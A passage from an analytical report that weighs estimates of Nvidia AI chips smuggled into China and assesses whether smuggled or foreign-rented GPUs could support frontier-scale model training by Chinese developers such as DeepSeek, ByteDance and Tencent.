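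Epoch AI blended the two estimates by averaging draws from one simulation with draws from the other, giving the export estimate more weight. The blended median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate, even though that had less weight, because both simulations produce a minority of very high results. These raise the average more than the low draws reduce it. For example, a draw of 400,000 averaged equally with one of 1.6 million gives 1 million.

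Averaging also narrows the interval, because extreme draws on the two sides rarely coincide. This narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated, and here they may not be. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the servers on sale in China in mid-2025 could be the same ones that appear in the Supermicro indictment.

The uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, particularly at the low end. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000. This is hard to reconcile with its own export-side estimate, which gives a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 180,000.

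### How independent are the estimates?

CNAS's median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Besides the small sellers, Grunewald and Fist modelled a second channel, in which one to ten cloud companies in the region each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on at least 40 per cent of them. They put the chance that this channel was operating alongside the small sellers in 2024 at only 20 per cent. It looks more important now, because the two largest cases in Epoch AI's database both involve very large purchases by a single company in Southeast Asia.

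ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. It adds CNAS's estimate of 140,000 for 2024 to a median of 312,000 for 2025 from ChinaTalk's simulation of 200,000 draws. The median for 2025 was 240,000 before news of the Supermicro indictment, so that one case raised it by 30 per cent.

ChinaTalk calculated its interval for the total, 193,500 to 1,345,000, by adding the two years' lower bounds together and doing the same with their upper bounds. That range is too wide for a 90 per cent interval, unless any error in one year's estimate would come with a similar error in the other's.

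Epoch AI compared the medians year by year, using CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025. It gives the CNAS median as 136,000. The last column is computing power divided by the number of chips.

| Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

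Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. An A100, from the generation before the H100, counts as about 0.32 H100 equivalents (H100e), and a B200 as about 2.5. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about 67 per cent of the chips were Hoppers and most of the rest A100s, while Epoch AI put the Hopper share at about 83 per cent. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100. Using Epoch AI's conversion of those chips to 103,000 H100e would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e.

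Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's ratio of 1.44 H100e per chip implies a share nearer 30 per cent, if the rest were Hoppers. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is 54 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 30 per cent higher in number of chips, so the difference in chip mix accounts for nearly half the gap in H100e.

All three estimates lie well within one another's intervals, but they share so many inputs that this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk used CNAS's number for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for sellers and volumes. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and both 2026 estimates rely on the Supermicro indictment. If only the 25 distributors the Wall Street Journal's reporters contacted were genuine,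 the CNAS seller model's middle estimate for 2024 would drop from 118,000 chips to 39,000, and the other two estimates would fall as well.

On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added its smuggling estimate to its public data on who owns the world's AI chips. Later totals for China based on those data will include the estimate, so they won't be independent evidence for it.

Customs records are a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Importing the chips is generally legal in China, so importers there have little reason to hide the purchases, but smugglers in Malaysia have good reason to mislabel the shipments. At $35,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 91,000 chips.

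Part of the gap could also arise because the two customs services treat goods passing through Malaysia differently, or because some of the servers didn't contain controlled chips. However, the figure covers only one country. It's good evidence that smuggling reached at least tens of thousands of chips, which makes the bottom of CNAS's range look too low, but it doesn't show whether the total was 300,000 H100e or over a million.

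### Did smuggling fall in 2026?

Early in 2026 Grunewald forecast that smugglers would bring in about 20,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2,000 to 100,000. Measured by 8-bit speed, the central figure is 46,000 to 50,000 H100e, a tenth of Epoch AI's median for 2025, and the interval is about 5,000 to 250,000 H100e. If Grunewald was using the measure in the export rules, under which a B300 is worth nearly four H100s, the central figure is about 80,000 H100e, a sixth of Epoch AI's median.

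The forecast was so low mainly because Grunewald expected legal imports to replace smuggling. Grunewald projected that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with H200s bought under American licences making up 60 per cent and Huawei's chips 25 per cent. A company that can buy an H200 openly, with a warranty, has much less reason to pay a smuggler for a Hopper chip, though it might still want smuggled Blackwells. Epoch AI likewise suggested in April that the looser American rules and the break-up of several large smuggling operations could reduce smuggling.

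Enforcement had also tightened along the route. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, according to *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

The forecast implied that at least 440,000 legal H200s would reach China over the year, but most didn't arrive. In November Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China since December 2025. Nvidia's reported sales suggest a higher number, perhaps 80,000 to 96,000 in a single quarter, but even that is far short of the forecast. Chinese demand for smuggled chips must have stayed much stronger than Grunewald assumed, so the true number smuggled in 2026 is probably above 20,000 B300-equivalents.

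An earlier forecast also turned out too low. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there were a concerted effort. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high.

The direct evidence for 2026 consists of scattered finds. In October, Malaysia intercepted a shipment declared as electric components, which would contain about 350 chips if each was worth $35,000. That is far below every annual estimate, but one seizure is almost no evidence of how much got through.

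Cases also surface late. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that on 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace machines reportedly found in Shanghai to orders it sent to a buyer in Malaysia near the end of 2025. With a delay of about a year, finding few recorded cases for 2026 so far wouldn't show that smuggling had fallen.

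Some of the year's disclosures are more relevant to Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. The largest concerns Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. According to Grunewald, The Information cited two people who know Huang as saying that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which took about 240,000 banned chips into China.

This would be more than the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's database, and about half of its median estimate of 466,000 for all smuggled chips. If the report is accurate and the shipments are mostly separate from the known cases, the database contained only about 40 per cent of the chips now alleged to have been smuggled. That would be evidence against the high detection rates, since such a large operation had gone unnoticed. But the claim rests on two unnamed sources, the shipments may overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, and some of the chips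 may have arrived after 2025.

Nvidia later said that it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia counted every one. If so, the 50,000 missing chips should be removed from the estimate, which lowers the total at a 25 per cent detection rate from 610,000 H100e to 430,000.

That account warrants caution. Nvidia hasn't said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses, and two of the eight data-centre operators it said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Huang also testified in December that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, which is hard to reconcile with a complete count. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

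Neither disclosure is strong enough evidence to change the estimate much. Epoch AI's median still seems a reasonable working figure for the end of 2025, though it would not be surprising if the true number were half or double that.

### Working condition, location and ownership

The estimates count all chips that arrived in China, including some that no longer work. ChinaTalk says its total doesn't subtract burned-out chips. Nvidia won't service smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk says it's unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

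GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent shops in China that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Local technicians can evidently keep some hardware working, but some smuggled chips end up as spare parts for others. The number of working chips must therefore be lower than the number that arrived, by an amount nobody has measured.

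The totals also don't show where the chips are or how many are in the same building. Epoch AI's sources suggest that many sales were small. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

Few locations of smuggled chips have been confirmed, and the reports seldom give quantities. Tom's Hardware reports B300s in the network of state-owned China Telecom. According to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang.

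It is just as unclear who owns the chips, and many of the known buyers are not AI developers. An electrical appliance maker was the customer for one of the larger orders in Epoch AI's database, 2,400 H100s for $120 million. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts.

The company using a chip may not own it, either. Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald show Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. If such arrangements are common, a developer could be using far more smuggled chips than it has bought.

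## Can smuggled chips be assembled into a frontier-scale cluster?

If all 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power worked as one cluster at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is 20 times the low estimate for a late-2026 frontier run, and more than Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model. But many separate companies hold these chips, so the useful question is how large a share one developer would have to control for a frontier run.

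| Target | H100s for a 90-day run | Share of 660,000 H100e | Share of 290,000 H100e (low end of the estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-2026 frontier, low | 33,000 | 5% | 11% |
| Late-2026 frontier, high | 98,000 | 15% | 34% |
| 2025 frontier (Grok 4, estimated) | 163,000 | 25% | 56% |
| Next generation (Nesov's guess) | 490,000 | 74% | More than all of it |

The true shares are somewhat higher, because some of the chips have stopped working and others are old A100s. Still, a developer that controlled a tenth of the smuggled chips might well be able to train a frontier model.

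### Who has been buying

Much of what is known about the buyers comes from a July 2025 Financial Times investigation. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the investigation as based on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The newspaper found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. Most were B200s in ordinary servers, with some GB200 racks.

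Business Today's *Over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China* (2025) reports that one Shanghai distributor handled nearly $400 million of B200 systems and charged up to $500,000 for each. The article calls them racks, but they were almost certainly eight-chip servers, because a 72-chip rack costs several million dollars. At $500,000 per server, the distributor would have sold about 6,400 B200s, less than half of the 14,000 that the low frontier case requires.

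The whole $1 billion would buy about 16,000 B200s. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of B200s and older chips and estimates 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. Either way, a single buyer would have needed most of what the black market sold in those three months to build the smallest plausible frontier cluster.

The customers were largely third-party data-centre operators, which rent their machines to others. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a network of such operators and middlemen. The Financial Times found that large Chinese companies with global operations mostly avoided buying the chips. These companies have the money for a very large cluster, but they also have the most to lose if the United States punishes them.

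The chips may still be used together, because an operator can buy from several sellers and rent all the chips to one developer. The number of buyers is therefore only a rough guide to the number of clusters.

### The plans for Xinjiang

Bloomberg reported much larger plans in the same month. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, approved 39 data-centre projects, whose backers hoped to install about 115,000 H100s and H200s. Bloomberg took the numbers from investment approvals, tenders and company filings.

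About 70 per cent of the capacity, or 80,500 chips, was meant for a single state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. In one cluster, those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, not far below the high estimate for late 2026. This is the only reported plan to use restricted chips inside China that is clearly large enough for a frontier run. Most of the others were far smaller. For example, the energy company Nyocor planned to install about 5,000 H100s in stages, starting with 2,000.

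It is much less clear whether the chips ever arrived. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts for AI computing services by June 2025. Work at Yiwu was continuing, and builders had put up a large solar power tower. But Tom's Hardware noted that there was no direct proof that China had the chips or would get them soon. No public account since then seems to show the site full of Nvidia hardware.

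Bloomberg's sources doubted that any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000 advanced chips, and two senior Biden administration officials put the number of restricted chips in China at about 25,000. That estimate now looks far too low, since Epoch AI's database of known allegations alone covers 157,000 chips. The doubts about supply therefore deserve less weight than they did in 2025. Another reason for caution, though, is that a company seeking a permit or investors has an incentive to name the best chips, whether or not it can get them.

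According to Chinese government statements, Xinjiang already has a data centre with 24,000 petaflops of computing power, equal to about 12,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. It may contain legal chips, such as H20s or Huawei's.

### Gathering enough chips

Buying 33,000 H100s would take 110 orders of 300 chips, a typical order size for one of the dealers in Epoch AI's sources. It would take seven orders of 4,800 chips, the largest single order in Epoch AI's list of black-market deals.

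Large orders draw attention. The appliance maker's order for 2,400 H100s, which Quartz also describes, was big enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment. The visit apparently didn't stop the sale, since the sale is listed in Epoch AI's database, which leaves out attempts known to have failed.

Many of the dealers are small, but Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's database. A buyer with access to one of these big channels could avoid the small dealers entirely, which makes small lots less of an obstacle.

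Time may be a bigger problem. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 amounts to 40,000 H100e a month. A buyer who secured a tenth of that would need eight months to collect enough for the low frontier case and two years for the high one. By then, American developers would have added capacity too, and the frontier would probably be well beyond 98,000 H100s. The buyer would also end up with several generations of chips. With ordinary data parallelism, the fast chips would be limited to the speed of the slow ones, unless the developer gave the slow ones less work or used a method like Decoupled DiLoCo.

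### Connecting and repairing them

An eight-chip server normally contains its own network cards, but a cluster also needs switches and cables. In a standard design with 64-port switches, two layers can connect at most 2,048 chips at full speed, using 96 switches. A larger cluster needs a third layer, and one with 33,000 chips needs about 2,600 switches and 100,000 cables.

Assembling smuggled chips into a frontier-scale cluster takes serious engineering, but export controls probably can't prevent it. Chinese companies make both switches and the optical modules that carry data between them, so the buyer doesn't have to smuggle those parts. The 72-chip racks are harder to assemble because the fast links among their chips are built into the rack, and anyone who takes one apart for shipping has to rebuild those links.

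Nvidia has said that building data centres from smuggled parts is "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services and supports only authorised products. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making smuggling look unattractive, but its claim is partly right. Tom's Hardware notes that the lack of support may not matter for a small research installation, but companies usually bring in Nvidia's specialists to set up machines with thousands or tens of thousands of chips.

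Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's technical support helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, which it could buy legally. The claim comes from a letter by John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee. DeepSeek's success with 2,048 H800s is therefore imperfect evidence of what a Chinese team could do with smuggled chips and no help from Nvidia. DeepSeek's engineers did, though, keep what they had learned when they moved to newer hardware.

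No public source gives a failure rate for a smuggled cluster, so this estimate takes Meta's average of 47,000 chip-hours between interruptions as a starting point. At that rate, a job on 33,000 chips would stop every 85 minutes, or about 1,500 times in 90 days. Many interruptions need only a restart, but even if every one required a new chip, the operator would use spares equal to nearly 5 per cent of the cluster.

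Smuggled hardware may well be less reliable, because people have taken it apart, moved it and reassembled it, and nobody honours the warranty. If it failed three times as often, the job would stop every 28 minutes, and the operator might need 14 per cent more chips as spares. Good software for saving and resuming the run could keep it going despite these stops. Unreliable hardware would make a frontier run slower and more expensive, but not impossible, if the team was good and had bought plenty of spares.

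### Paying for them, powering them and hiding them

Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones. In Epoch AI's cases, brokers resold one set of servers for 28 per cent more than they had paid and another for about twice as much. At $500,000 for eight B200s, the servers would cost about $900 million in the low frontier case and $2.7 billion in the high case. Even at double the price, they would cost less than the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. The premium could stop a start-up, but it would be unlikely to stop one of China's largest internet companies or a determined government.

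Electricity is even less of a constraint. An H100 draws 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that. A cluster of 33,000 would need around 46 megawatts, and one of 98,000 about 140. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity, more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and that Chinese builders can deliver 100 megawatts in 12 months. Eight-chip servers can run on air cooling, so an existing hall might be able to house them, but the 72-chip racks require liquid cooling.

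Bloomberg reported that the Blackwells in the Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang included a GB300 rack, though Jensen Huang once claimed that Nvidia's Blackwell racks were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries the report, says that a Chinese company had offered the hardware as collateral for a $14 million loan and that the documents included a serial number.

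Gigabyte traced the hardware to its Malaysian customer and called the rack a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it got from Malaysia to Shanghai is unconfirmed. One rack should cost about $5 million at legal prices, and lenders rarely advance more than their collateral is worth, so the borrower probably pledged other equipment too. Even with that equipment, this falls far short of a frontier cluster, which would need nearly 200 such racks in the low case.

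Outsiders have little chance of spotting the chips once they are running. Tom's Hardware reports that the Israeli security firm Lava detected 32 B300s, only four servers' worth, in China Telecom's network but couldn't work out where they were. Satellite pictures can show a large data centre, but not whether its machines contain Nvidia or Huawei chips. The owners also don't generally have to hide the chips from the Chinese authorities.

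The known cases were discovered largely through luck and careless paperwork. A company that kept chip models out of its permits and loan documents might well escape notice, at least until former employees talked about what they had seen.

### DeepSeek's Blackwells

The detailed claims about a leading developer using smuggled hardware concern DeepSeek. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (December 2025) reported that the company was using several thousand Blackwells to develop its next major model. Six people with knowledge of the matter said that intermediaries had sent the chips to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them, then taken the servers apart and imported the equipment into China in pieces.

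The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the first data centres were in Southeast Asia and that Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the hardware there. The dealers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers because these are easier to transport and maintain. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) likewise reports that the chips left only after the data centres had passed an inspection by server companies. If this is accurate, the inspectors could confirm that the machines had been installed, but not that they would stay there.

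*DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips* reports that an Nvidia spokesperson called the scheme "farfetched" and said the company had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom" data centres and had received no tips about them. Nvidia also promised to investigate any credible tip, according to Alleyne (2025) in *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*.

Nvidia's reply isn't strong evidence against the claim, even if it was honest, because a scheme that passed inspection would have given the company little to notice. Nvidia had also said in July 2025 that it had no evidence of any diversion, and Jensen Huang has since accepted that smuggling happens. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case also makes the method seem less farfetched.

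A senior Trump administration official supported part of the account in February 2026. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in a cluster at the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment this time, and DeepSeek did not respond.

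The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips from the model, but some evidently survived. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* described Will DePue's analysis of published model weights. Weights start out as random numbers whose pattern can depend on how many processor cores the chip has. DePue found faint remains of these starting values in the finished weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips.

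Both versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips. The smaller one, V4-Flash, matched the B200 or B300, which usually come in eight-chip servers, so it fits The Information's account. The larger V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly as 72-chip racks. So DeepSeek probably had access to hardware that the reported scheme doesn't explain. It may have rented racks abroad, or smugglers may have moved some racks after all.

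DePue's analysis makes it very likely that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but it can't show where they were. The Information's sources and the American official say they were in China. Only The Information's sources say that smugglers dismantled the servers abroad, and no prosecutor has publicly charged anyone over it.

If "several thousand" means 5,000 B200s, DeepSeek could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with them in 90 days. That is ten times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and about a third of the low frontier case. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take eight and a half months, and reaching 3 × 10²⁶ would take more than two years. Even 9,000 B200s, about the upper limit of "several thousand", would yield only 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. DePue's own estimates are lower, at 1,000 to 1,500 chips for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro.

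A company's total chip holdings are easily mistaken for a single cluster. Tom's Hardware writes that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a cluster of 50,000 Hopper chips, including 30,000 H20s, but that figure is more plausibly an estimate of everything the company owns. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on 2,048 H800s. Even if all 50,000 chips were in one cluster, they would amount to only 24,500 H100 equivalents.

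TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at the data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, part of a project that could eventually draw about a gigawatt. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. That would leave its Nvidia chips free for training but wouldn't give it more of them.

### Could one buyer have done it?

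The Supermicro case is the best evidence that someone could have built a much larger cluster. If half the chips that the front company bought for $2.5 billion were B200s, it bought about 27,500 B200s and as many Hoppers. If three quarters of all these chips reached China, this one channel delivered over 20,000 of each type, enough together for about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A customer who obtained two thirds of the B200s and no Hoppers would have had enough compute for the low frontier case.

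The buyer wouldn't have to put all the chips in one place. With low-communication training, eight sites of about 2,700 B200s each could in principle do the same work. This allows for Epoch AI's estimate that splitting a run this way takes 1.5 times as much compute. Each site would be about half the size of the cluster DeepSeek reportedly has. Nobody has shown that low-communication training works at this scale, but a developer with good fibre links between its sites might not need it.

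A rich, patient buyer with access to a major smuggling channel could probably overcome the physical obstacles to building a frontier cluster, though it would be slow to assemble, expensive and awkward to run. However, the Supermicro indictment describes multiple customers and delivery addresses, and the Financial Times found many operators sharing the market.

No public evidence shows that any single buyer has gathered enough smuggled chips for a frontier run. The largest smuggled cluster that detailed reporting attributes to one developer is DeepSeek's, with several thousand Blackwells. DePue's estimates also give little sign of a bigger one. They put the five Chinese training runs they cover at roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells each, and even the top of the widest range, 8,000 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, is well short of 14,000. But the method works only on models with public weights, so it can't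 detect a large cluster that a company uses for a closed model or for inference.

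## Can frontier models be trained on GPUs rented abroad?

A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad avoids most of the difficulties of building a cluster from smuggled chips. The foreign owner buys the chips openly, gets Nvidia's warranty and technical help, and can put tens of thousands of them in one building on one fast network. Until November 2026, US law generally allowed the owner to serve Chinese customers.

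By late 2025 some of China's largest developers were training models on GPUs rented abroad. Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were training their latest models in data centres across Southeast Asia, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times (*China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, The Irish Times). Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. The practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. Whether any developer had enough rented chips in one place for a frontier run depends on the individual deals.

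### The known deals

The best-documented deals are small. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Noah Tan (2026), recounts the case.

ByteDance has a cluster of almost the same size in Norway. It rents the 2,304 B200s from the British neocloud Nscale and accounted for nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025, according to Dina (2026) in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. The official tenant is Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Nscale never mentions ByteDance in its filings for a US stock-market listing, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. ByteDance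 also uses an Nscale site in Iceland, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026).

A much bigger ByteDance cluster is planned in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes 500 racks of 72 chips, worth around $2.5 billion, which Aolani Cloud would own and run. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so the order would expand its hardware roughly 25-fold, and it is unclear who is financing it. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

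Tencent has at least three deals to rent chips abroad. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. SoftwareSeni's *The AI Overwatch Act and Remote Access Security Act* names the provider as Datasection and the location as Osaka. In 2026 Tencent signed a five-year lease worth about $7 billion for around 100,000 chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). It also plans to lease about 6,000 GB300s at an Nscale site in Indonesia, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026).

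Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL in Johor, the state next to Singapore. Nobody seems to have published how many chips there were.

The largest arrangement, also in Johor, is between ByteDance and Oracle. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credit the arrangement with making Johor the second-largest AI hub in the world. An outside forecast from early 2026 put the two companies' largest joint cluster at perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents that summer.

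That cluster is probably at Nusajaya, a campus in Johor run by the data-centre company DayOne. The website BeBeez reports that DayOne works with Oracle to serve ByteDance. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the campus held 282,000 H100e in January 2026 and 584,000 by 2 October. The forecast of 250,000 B300s equals 575,000 to 625,000 H100e by 8-bit speed, and the October estimate falls within that range. The identification is still an inference, because Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown and some of ByteDance's capacity could be at Kempas, DayOne's other Johor site.

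| Tenant | Owner or operator of the chips | Place | Chips | Stage in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Not named | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | In use by November 2025 | Noah Tan |
| ByteDance | Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200s | In use | Dina |
| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Planned; first payments reportedly made | Tom's Hardware |
| ByteDance, probably | Oracle, probably | Nusajaya, Johor | 584,000 H100e | About half running since January; the rest probably running by October | Epoch AI |
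| Tencent | Datasection | Osaka, Japan | 15,000 B200s | Contract signed; number running unclear | Noah Tan, SoftwareSeni |
| Tencent | Oracle | Several sites in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type not given | Lease signed; number running unclear | Dina |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | Planned | EconoTimes |
| Alibaba | Speedmatrix | Johor, Malaysia | Unknown | Reported in use; current status unclear | Tan Ai Leng |

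The January figure for Nusajaya is more certain than the October one. Six buildings looked complete in January, and DayOne said that month that 390 megawatts were in service at its Johor sites. Epoch AI last saw the remaining four buildings in April, when workers were still busy at the edges. It assumed the buildings would take three more months to finish and the chips another three to reach full capacity.

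The deals whose tenant, chip count and use are all reasonably clear cover only about 4,600 Blackwells, plus Aolani's H100s. If all of Aolani's $100 million had gone to H100 servers at $280,000 each, that would add nearly 2,900 chips. Whether rental can supply enough chips for a frontier training run therefore depends mainly on Nusajaya and on Tencent's lease from Oracle, and the evidence on both is indirect.

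### What the clusters could train

The next table shows how much computation each cluster could do in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, and compares it with the low and high cases for a late-2026 frontier run and with the estimate for Grok 4. The Nusajaya row is calculated assuming 34,000 H100s in the first two buildings and B300s, at 2.4 H100e each, in the others. Tencent's row is a range because its Oracle chips could be Hoppers or Blackwells.

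| Cluster | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of low case (10²⁶) | Multiple of high case (3 × 10²⁶) | Multiple of Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, 2,300 Blackwells | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Tencent and Nscale, 6,000 GB300s | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Tencent and Datasection, 15,000 B200s | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| ByteDance and Aolani, 36,000 B200s | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
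| Tencent and Oracle, 100,000 chips | 3.1–7 × 10²⁶ | 3.1–7 | 1–2.3 | 0.6–1.4 |
| Nusajaya, January 2026 | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Nusajaya, October 2026 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 17 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

INF Tech's cluster of 2,300 Blackwells could do nearly five times the work of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, but it is too small to train a new frontier model. The low case needs about six times as many Blackwells, and the high case about 19 times as many. Noah Tan writes that the cluster was enough to fine-tune frontier models (adjust finished ones for a particular purpose) but "orders of magnitude" too small to train new ones, which overstates the gap. The gap approaches two orders of magnitude only for the next generation of models, which Nesov guesses would need around 210,000 B200s. INF Tech could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 18 months, but the model would be well behind the frontier by then.

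Elsewhere in the article, Noah Tan calls cloud compute "more than sufficient for training frontier models". This is compatible with the remark about INF Tech, because a richer company could rent enough chips for a frontier run even if a start-up did not.

Tencent's Japanese cluster could only just complete a low-case run in three months. At 20 per cent utilisation, about what Wojdyla and his colleagues achieved with a difficult model on 72-chip racks, the run would take six months. The Aolani cluster would still complete it in 90 days at that rate, but there is no public confirmation that its racks are in place.

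Nusajaya is far larger, with 473 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about three times the average for the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, though the largest of those exceed 1,000 megawatts. Fortune (2025) notes that a 500-megawatt site running continuously uses more electricity than all the households in Johor Bahru, the state's largest city.

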